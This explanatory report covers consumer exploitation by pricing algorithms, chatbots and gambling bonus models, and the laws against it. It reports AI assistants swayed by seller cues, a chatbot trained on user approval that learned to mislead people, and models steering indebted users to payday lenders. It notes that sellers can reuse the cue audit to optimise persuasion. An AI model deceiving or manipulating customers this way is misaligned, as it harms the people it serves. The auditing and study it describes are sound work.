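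A reporter can act out behaviour that it would be wrong to ask of a volunteer, as Pearson and Alcantara did when they tested DraftKings with reckless betting. A test with one account can show that a safeguard failed once, but not how often it fails or why. The company can also end the test by closing the account. DraftKings closed Pearson's "at DraftKings' discretion" in late October 2026, about a month after the story appeared, though he hadn't bet for months. It may have had an ordinary reason, but nobody can now use that account to see whether DraftKings changed how it treated him.

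### Testing chatbots for manipulation

Testers need to check more than a chatbot's facts, as the sponsored flight recommendations showed. A better test has the chatbot talk to similar customers under two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that rewards sales. The tester then compares what the customers chose, what the chatbot left out and whether the customers regretted their choices after learning the full facts. A difference in choices shows that the sales instructions changed people's decisions. If customers were just as happy with what they got, that difference doesn't show exploitation.

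General tests such as *DarkBench* can show that a model is capable of manipulation, but not what it does in a particular shop. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) points out that the same answer from a shopping assistant may or may not be a failure, depending on the product's category, condition and price. For example, "This will last for years" may be good advice about a new laptop but bad advice about a used one with a worn battery.

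A company can also change a chatbot's instructions the day after a test, so the tester needs the live version, with its real instructions and stock, and should repeat the test unannounced.

### Measuring a seller's influence in money

When the customer uses an AI shopping assistant, the tester can measure how easily a seller sways it. Allouah and colleagues, among others, measured how often a cue such as a badge changed an assistant's choice. That tells a customer little about what the cue could cost her, and once an assistant picks a product almost every time, it is impossible to see whether one cue is stronger than another. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, solved this by raising the price until the cue stopped working:

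1. They took two products with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications.
2. They added one sentence to the description of one of them, such as "Only a few left in stock."
3. They asked a language model which product it would recommend to a customer.
4. They raised the price of the product with the added sentence in steps, up to 26 percent above the other's.
5. They recorded the price increase at which the model chose it only half the time.

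They call that increase the cue's *price-equivalent*. They asked the model 24 times for each pair of products at each price, swapping which product came first and which one had the sentence. With this swapping, a model that always picks the first product would choose the one with the sentence half the time, so it would look indifferent between the two. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, picked the first product in about 97 percent of trials.

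The full audit covered seven models, six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines, in 113,472 trials. These are some of the results for GPT-4o and headphones:

| Added sentence | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| A neutral factual sentence | About 100% | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
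| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", when the rival's page says that 1 in 10 returns it | 72% | 22.3% |

The low-stock claim is worth much less in money than the claim that buyers keep the product, although it looks stronger by the usual measure. GPT-4o stopped favoring the product with the low-stock claim as soon as its price rose slightly. On a 130-dollar pair of headphones, the best-seller claim was worth about 17 dollars and the claim that buyers keep the product about 29.

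Only the last row is clear evidence of a mistake, because "9 out of 10 keep it" and "1 out of 10 returns it" mean the same thing, and a customer who understood this wouldn't want to pay 29 dollars for the wording. A product that 10,000 people have bought may be better, so an assistant could reasonably pay more for it. GPT-4o was more sensible about endorsements. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8 percent on headphones but only about 2 percent on a coffee machine.

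The best-seller claim was worth 1.8 percent to Claude Sonnet and 13.4 percent to Llama-3.3-70B. A high figure can also mean that a model ignores prices. Amazon's Nova Micro still chose the product with the best-seller claim at more than double the price, but it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44 percent of the time when one cost 10 percent more. Buecheler and colleagues therefore recommend running the test with identical products alongside the test of the best-seller claim.

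The percentages are approximate. Rewording the request to the model changed the strongest results by up to 8 points, and results also varied between products. Most of the models tested are now old, and real assistants read reviews and compare more than two products. A developer could also train an assistant to ignore the sentences used in the audit but still be swayed by others, so auditors should keep some wordings secret.

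Sellers can use the same test. When Buecheler and colleagues used it to pick the best of nine sentences for headphones, the chosen sentence had an effect 13.3 percentage points larger than the average of the nine. They released their code and data, but not a ready-made collection of optimised sales descriptions.

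## Laws and rules against exploitation

A regulator can act against a company for profiting from its customers' mistakes only if a law forbids the practice, and few laws mention mistakes. Legislators have instead required companies to disclose information, banned particular practices or uses of data, imposed duties to act in the customer's interest, and given regulators access to companies' systems.

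### Notices about personalised prices

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025. A business that uses a customer's personal data in an algorithm to set her price must clearly display this sentence, as printed by the New York State Senate: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025) lists the main exemptions: insurers, other regulated financial firms, and some transport and delivery services that use location to price a trip. Customers can't sue under the law. According to BCLP's *New York's Sweeping Algorithmic Pricing Reforms*, the state attorney general can seek $1,000 per violation without proving that the price harmed anyone.

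The law doesn't cover a shop that charges everyone the same prices but puts expensive products at the top of one customer's search results. It also doesn't cover random price tests that use no personal data, and Instacart described its own tests this way. The attorney general has written to Instacart to check that description, according to Mondaq's *Amidst Uncertainty From FTC, States Zero In On Dynamic And Algorithmic Pricing*.

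The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wants companies to tell customers when a price is personalised. Its warning to retailers, which the press reported in October 2026, appears to rest on a proposal dated 19 August, *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026). The agency says Congress hasn't given it the power to ban personalised pricing outright. But it enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and it argues that hiding a personalised price probably breaks that law when customers reasonably expect everyone to pay the same.

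The seller would have to disclose that the price is personalized, what it is based on and what types of data went into it. Calling the price "specially selected" wouldn't be enough, but the seller could probably comply by saying that it had used the customer's past purchases through the same account to estimate how much she would pay.

The statement gives seven examples of undisclosed pricing that would concern the agency. In one, a hotel charges a guest more because it infers from her data that she is travelling to a funeral. In another, a ride-hailing app charges a customer more because she has no competitor's app on her phone. These customers understand the room and the ride, but they wrongly think that everyone pays the same price, so they have less reason to look elsewhere. A notice can correct that mistake.

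A notice that an algorithm set a customer's price helps her less if she overestimates the product's value. The earlier customer who thought a 50-dollar product was worth 80 dollars would still think so after reading the notice, and would buy it unless she found it cheaper at another shop.

The FTC's statement is only a proposal, and even a final version wouldn't bind companies, so the agency would have to prove a breach of existing law each time. The agency also declined to say whether a fully disclosed personal price can be unfair. InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* points out that the proposal has no exception for personal prices below the usual one, so shops may have to put the notice on discounts too. The Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans* (2026) argues that the agency should go beyond disclosure and limit what businesses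 do with the data.

Since 2022, an amendment to the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell customers when a price has been personalised automatically. Like New York's law, it doesn't require sellers to say whether the customer is paying more or less than other people.

### Whether notices change behaviour

Little public evidence exists yet on how shoppers react to New York's notice. Other notices about sellers' behavior have had small effects. When Salvi and colleagues added a warning and "Sponsored" labels to a persuasive chatbot, participants became better at naming the promoted books but chose them almost as often.

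American credit card statements must show the monthly payment that would clear the balance in three years, and the interest this would save compared with making minimum payments. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) found that slightly more people paid that amount once statements showed it, but found no change in overall payments.

Disclosure works better when it changes the number customers already compare. At StubHub, people who saw the fees from the start spent less. The FTC's Fees Rule has required sellers of live-event tickets and short stays to advertise the full price since 12 May 2025. In April 2026, the agency announced that StubHub was refunding $10 million in fees over deceptive ticket pricing. Britain has applied a similar rule to most consumer sales since April 2025.

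These rules cover only fees that the customer can't avoid, so they don't cover the rental firm's 12-dollar roadside package, which she could have declined by unticking the box. A separate European Union rule entitles customers to a refund if the seller added an extra through a pre-ticked box. This protects them better than a notice would, because they can claim the money back even if they didn't notice the charge at the time.

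### New York's proposal on AI and gambling offers

*New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction* (Pearson, 2026) describes two rules for online sportsbooks that New York's gambling regulators formally proposed on 9 October 2026. One would require sportsbooks to use fixed thresholds to identify bettors at risk and then check in with them, as New Jersey already requires. The other would bar sportsbooks from using AI to customise bonuses or wagers. A leading advocate of tighter regulation called the rules nothing more than "the appearance of reform."

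The first rule may change little at DraftKings, which says it already follows New Jersey's thresholds. Joe Early crossed thresholds of this kind as he rose through the VIP programme, and he kept receiving perks.

The second rule would apply to an uplift model that decides which bettors get a bonus. If the casino in the earlier example had to send its bonus to all three customers, it would lose 3 dollars overall instead of gaining 30, so it would probably shrink the bonus or drop it. Some customers would miss out on free money, but the customer the model picked would be better off on average, because the bonus led her to lose an extra 50 dollars.

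However, the proposal addresses sports betting, whereas DraftKings tested its elasticity model on casino customers. A sportsbook could also avoid using AI by sending a bonus to everyone who lost more than 500 dollars last week, or by letting VIP hosts choose who gets one. The rule may not cover raising a losing customer's stake limit, which is neither a bonus nor a wager. It also would not affect a parlay page that every customer sees.

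Read literally, the ban might also stop a sportsbook from using a model like Shannin's to remove likely problem gamblers from its bonus list. Regulators could avoid this by letting companies use AI to withhold offers for customers' protection.

### State and city bans on personalised prices

Legislators in at least 30 states considered pricing bills in 2026, according to *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* (Durbin, 2026). *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (Skadden, 2026) and *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) cover most of the bans below.

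| Place | What the ban covers | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maryland | Using personal data to set higher food prices, in shops and delivery apps | In force since 1 October |
| New Jersey | Personalised prices for groceries | Signed on 23 July |
| Seattle | Personalised prices | Signed in October |
| New York City | Personalised prices at retailers and other businesses | Approved by the council on 12 November |
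| New York State | Personalised prices, with exemptions for some industries | Passed in June, awaiting the governor |
| California | Personalised prices at retailers | Failed on 31 August |

Connecticut has also had a surveillance pricing law since 1 October. Holland & Knight (2026) describes it as a disclosure requirement, while EPIC's *New York Becomes Third State to Pass Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) counts it as a ban. New Jersey's law is the first state ban that lets customers sue. New York City can fine a company up to $1,000 per violation.

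The New York State bill, the One Fair Price Act, defines surveillance pricing as using an algorithm and personal data to offer different customers different prices for the same thing. Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) notes that the definition leaves out genuine custom discounts. Prices could still change with demand if the algorithm didn't use personal data. Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026) says the governor, Kathy Hochul, has until 31 December to act on the bill.

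New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill as they sign it. Supporters fear that Hochul will weaken this one, though some hope she will strengthen it. The American Economic Liberties Project's *NY's Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026) asks her to remove the industry exemptions and restore customers' right to sue, which legislators cut before the vote.

California has twice failed to pass a broad ban on data-based pricing. Bloomberg Government's *Sponsor Pulls California Data-Based Pricing Bill* (2025) reports that a Senate committee narrowed a 2025 bill to groceries, and its sponsor, Chris Ward, dropped it for the year rather than accept the weaker version. LegiScan's *CA AB2564* shows that his 2026 bill passed the Assembly 42 to 21 in May and the Senate 22 to 14 on 31 August. The Assembly then had until midnight to agree to the Senate's amendments.

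The California Assembly didn't vote on the surveillance pricing bill in time. Gizmodo's *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk* describes a missed deadline, while Consumer Watchdog's *Surveillance Pricing Bill Dies After CA Assembly Buys Into Small Business Fear* says the Assembly declined to take up the vote. Both accounts could be right. The bill needed 41 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, so it would have failed if two of its 42 supporters had changed their minds.

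### The argument over discounts

Businesses mainly object that bans will take discounts away from customers. The Business Council of New York State made this argument on 1 December when it urged Hochul to veto the bill (Bolt 2026, *NYS Surveillance Pricing bill could limit discounts; Business Council urges veto*). The California Chamber of Commerce had warned in 2025 that a ban would disrupt loyalty programmes.

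The ZipRecruiter experiment by Dubé and Misra gives the objection some support. A ban would have taken away the saving that most employers got from personalised prices, although employers as a group would have been better off with the best single price. According to the FTC's statement, the wider research similarly suggests that personalised pricing tends to raise profits while helping some customers and hurting others, and that customers become less likely to benefit as the methods improve.

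Supporters of a ban on surveillance pricing argue that the practice takes advantage of people when they are most vulnerable. The New York City Council cited a whistleblower's claim that a ride-hailing app charged customers more when their phone batteries were low. The ban would cover this even though it isn't exploitation in the sense used here, since the customer may know exactly what she is paying.

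A ban on using personal data to set different prices is easier to enforce than a rule against exploiting customers' mistakes, because an investigator has to show only that the algorithm used the data and doesn't need to find out what customers believed. The ban protects all customers, including those who overestimate a product, but it also prevents lower personalized prices for people such as students on tight budgets.

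Most of the bans exempt discounts so that shops can keep offering them, but this creates a loophole. A shop that wants 80 dollars from one customer and 50 from another can charge everyone 80 and send the second customer a 30-dollar coupon. California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 2564* (2026) describes an April version of the California bill that would have required the shop to publish who qualified for a discount and offer it to all of them. The shop could also have charged customers different prices if they cost different amounts to serve.

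Those conditions would stop a shop from secretly sending coupons only to people who its algorithm predicted would refuse the full price. But the shop could still publish a coupon on a page that few people read. Customers who found the page would pay 50 dollars and the rest 80. The shop would then sort customers by attention instead of by data, much as the rental firm does with its pre-ticked box.

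Maryland's wording leaves a different loophole, because it prohibits using personal data to set *higher* prices. A shop could call $80 its normal price and $50 a discounted price, and a regulator would have to show that the normal price was really $50.

### European rules on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation by AI systems since 2 February 2025. Violations can bring fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

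Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It also applies only if the system distorts people's behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

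Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act doesn't cover ordinary biases, such as overlooking a fee or overestimating one's own betting skill, because people of every age and income have them. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices support this reading. Under the guidelines, temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count as a specific economic situation, but loneliness doesn't, since anyone can be lonely.

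Exploiting ordinary cognitive biases can fall under Article 5(1)(a), which isn't limited to particular groups, and the guidelines mention it as a form of manipulation. The ban applies to manipulative "effect" as well as purpose, and according to the guidelines it can cover a system that picked up manipulative techniques in training. That matters for a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained on users' approval, which learned to mislead people without being told to.

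The other conditions exclude much of what companies do:

- The rental firm's pre-ticked box costs each customer 12 dollars, which is hardly significant harm to her. Article 5(1)(a) also mentions harm to a group, so a regulator could argue that 12 dollars from each of a million customers qualifies, but that is far from certain.
- A shop that charges someone 80 dollars because she overestimates a product hasn't used any technique on her. It has only predicted what she will pay.
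- A chatbot that steers a person in financial trouble to a payday lender, as models did when Wu and colleagues tested them, is a much better fit. Her economic situation makes her vulnerable and the loan could do her serious harm.
- A casino's bonus model might be covered if it picks out people with a gambling disorder, provided that the disorder counts as a disability.

The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices, whether or not they involve AI, if they could lead the average consumer to a purchase she wouldn't otherwise make. It doesn't require significant harm. It also bans some tactics outright, including falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time. A countdown that restarts whenever someone reloads the page is illegal if it makes such a claim.

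The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive describes the average consumer as "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that cognitive biases may still impair this consumer's judgement. The case concerned a bank that offered loans and insurance together, and the court refused to treat that practice as unfair in all circumstances. An authority can therefore rely on evidence about biases, but it must show that the particular design distorted people's choices.

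The directive also gives extra protection to groups that are vulnerable because of age, infirmity or "credulity". Credulity comes closer to describing a naive customer than anything in Article 5(1)(b), but it applies only where a trader could foresee that a clearly identifiable group was especially likely to be misled. People who overlook fees rarely form such a group, though a company that scores its customers may have identified one.

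The planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to deal more directly with dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. The Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so for now authorities must rely on existing laws.

### Britain's Consumer Duty

A company can obey every specific ban and still look for another way to profit from customers' mistakes. Britain's Consumer Duty tries to prevent this in finance with a general rule that a firm "must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers." Since July 2023, it has applied to products on sale. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial goals. The Financial Conduct Authority's examples of bad faith include exploiting people's behavioural biases to mislead them or create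 demand for a product.

The duty covers exploitation even when the firm says nothing false, as when CFD brokers charged a client overnight interest on both of two opposing bets. But a client who understood and accepted a product's risks can't claim that the firm broke the duty merely because she lost money. This is close to the distinction between informing customers and exploiting them.

Enforcement of the FCA's Consumer Duty is weak. Customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman but can't sue a firm for breaching the duty, and the FCA was still finding unjustified overnight rates in 2025. The duty also applies only to financial services, so it covers a bet on a share price with a CFD broker but not a bet on a football match with a sportsbook.

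### A duty of loyalty for AI agents

*An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) proposes holding AI agents to the standards that lawyers and estate agents must meet. Under the common law of agency, someone who acts on another person's behalf must put that person's interests first and avoid conflicts of interest. In the paper's example, a travel assistant would have to find the cheapest flight that met the user's needs, even if an airline had paid the assistant's developer to recommend a different one.

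A program can't pay damages, so a company would have to owe the duty. If a customer uses an assistant from OpenAI or Google to shop around for a flight, the company that runs the assistant is the natural choice, because it has offered to act for her. The company would breach the duty by accepting secret payments to favour a sponsor's flight.

The duty of loyalty is harder to assign when the agent belongs to the seller. Walmart's shopping assistant, Sparky, works for Walmart, so ordinary agency law would require it to be loyal to Walmart, as it requires of a human shop assistant. Owens and Law report that shoppers who used Sparky spent roughly 35 percent more than those who didn't. That difference shows why Walmart would want an assistant that sells, though Sparky may not have caused it, since people with more to buy may be more likely to ask for help.

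A law could require a shop to act in the customer's best interest when its AI assistant gives personal advice. American stockbrokers earn money when their customers trade, and since 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission has required them to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. Under a similar rule, Walmart would owe this duty for what its assistant Sparky recommends, though it could still sell only its own products and profit from them.

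A lighter rule would require the seller to say plainly whom the assistant works for and to take responsibility for what the assistant says. Courts may already hold sellers responsible for their assistants' statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. But the sponsored flight recommendations that Wu and colleagues studied contained no false facts about the flights, so responsibility for false statements wouldn't have stopped them.

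Consent could also undermine a duty of loyalty. Owens and Law say an estate agent can't represent both buyer and seller, but many American states allow it if both agree. If an AI company could get the same permission through its terms of service, most users would give it without knowing. The law would need to forbid some conflicts of interest even when users had accepted the terms.

Developers may object that they can't fully control their models. Owens and Law reply that this is an argument against releasing the agents, not against regulating them. That seems too strong, since people release many useful products that sometimes fail. Rules could reasonably require developers to test whether their assistants recommend different products when a sponsor is paying, and to fix any that do. Such a test would also help with purchases more complex than a flight, where there is no single cheapest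 option to compare.

### Access to companies' systems

Most of these rules depend on facts that only the company has. On 28 October, the FTC ordered nine companies to disclose the data, tools and procedures they use to set prices and, in some cases, drivers' pay. The companies have 45 days from receiving an order to respond, and the agency can ask a court to compel them (James 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). Any company that received its order on 28 October must respond by 12 December.

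The orders are for a study and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Durbin reports that several companies have already issued denials. Delta says it has never used or planned a fare product that targets customers with individual offers based on personal data. Target says it doesn't use personal information to raise prices, which leaves open whether it uses such information to decide who gets a discount.

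In January 2026 California's attorney general used a privacy law to ask online retailers, grocery stores and hotels similar questions about their use of personal data in pricing and any pricing experiments they had run. According to Holland & Knight, he argues that a company may break the law if it sets prices using data it collected for another purpose. This would apply to a shop that used delivery addresses to guess customers' incomes, even in a state without a pricing ban. It wouldn't apply if the shop told customers in advance how it would use the data, or if it used a confusing page but no personal data.

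European regulators have more direct powers over the largest platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can order very large online platforms to provide access to their databases and algorithms, and approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks, including risks to consumer protection. These powers cover big marketplaces such as Amazon's but not a typical rental firm or sportsbook. The AI Act lets authorities inspect the documentation of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes credit scoring but not ordinary shop pricing.

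Massachusetts staff have suggested auditing sportsbooks' betting limits. Regular audits would catch more than a single study, because a company can change its software the week after it answers the study's questions.

### Whether firms recover the money elsewhere

Companies often warn that if a law stops them charging one fee, they will raise another price. In a competitive market, the theory of hidden fees agrees with them. Suppose a law caps the rental firm's extra at 4 dollars, half of the customers are still naive, and cancelling takes almost no effort:

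| | Advertised price | Naive customer pays | Sophisticated customer pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra of $12 | $74 | $86 | $74 |
| Extra capped at $4 | $78 | $82 | $78 |

The firm recovers all of the lost fee income, and the average customer still pays 80 dollars. The law still helps naive customers, who save 4 dollars each. That money comes from sophisticated customers, who each lose 4 dollars of a discount that the naive customers had been paying for.

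Real firms don't always recover the money they lose when a law restricts their fees. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues studied the Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009, which restricted late fees and charges for exceeding a credit limit. Using data on 160 million accounts, they compared consumer cards, which the law covered, with small-business cards, which it didn't, so a change that affected both kinds, such as the recession, would not distort the result much.

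The fee limits cut customers' borrowing costs by 1.6 percent of their average balance a year, or 32 dollars on a balance of 2,000. People with credit scores below 660 saved more than 5.3 percent. The researchers estimated the total saving at 11.9 billion dollars a year and found no sign that banks raised interest rates or reduced lending to compensate. They suggest this was because competition was imperfect and customers had paid little attention to the fees. Banks hadn't been using all of the fee income to attract customers with lower rates, so they had less reason to raise rates when they lost it.

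The same law limited banks' freedom to raise a customer's interest rate after learning more about her, which makes it a partial test of a ban on personalised prices. Nelson (2025), in *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market*, found that prices fell for riskier borrowers and those less sensitive to price. They rose for others, and more than 30 percent of the safest subprime borrowers faced prices above what they were willing to pay. Business groups are therefore right that some people lose when firms can't tailor prices, but in this market average prices fell and consumers gained overall.

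Rules requiring firms to advertise full prices also seem to cost them money that they can't easily recover. Since 2012, American airlines have had to include mandatory taxes and fees in their advertised fares. In *Hidden Baggage*, Bradley and Feldman (2020) compared routes with high and low taxes. On the heavily taxed routes, customers bore less of the tax after the rule, fewer people flew, and ticket revenue fell. Airlines had evidently benefited when customers overlooked the taxes. The rule didn't cover optional charges such as checked-bag fees, though, and ticket prices don't show whether airlines raised those instead.

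A firm can also respond to a fee cap by serving fewer people. *Who Pays the Price? Overdraft Fee Ceilings and the Unbanked* (Dlugosz, Melzer and Morgan, 2021) found that banks facing a cap on overdraft fees covered fewer overdrafts and offered fewer accounts. More cheques bounced, and fewer low-income households had a bank account. Some of those households may have lost a service they understood and would have paid for. A regulator that caps a fee therefore needs to track whom the firm turns away as well as what it charges.
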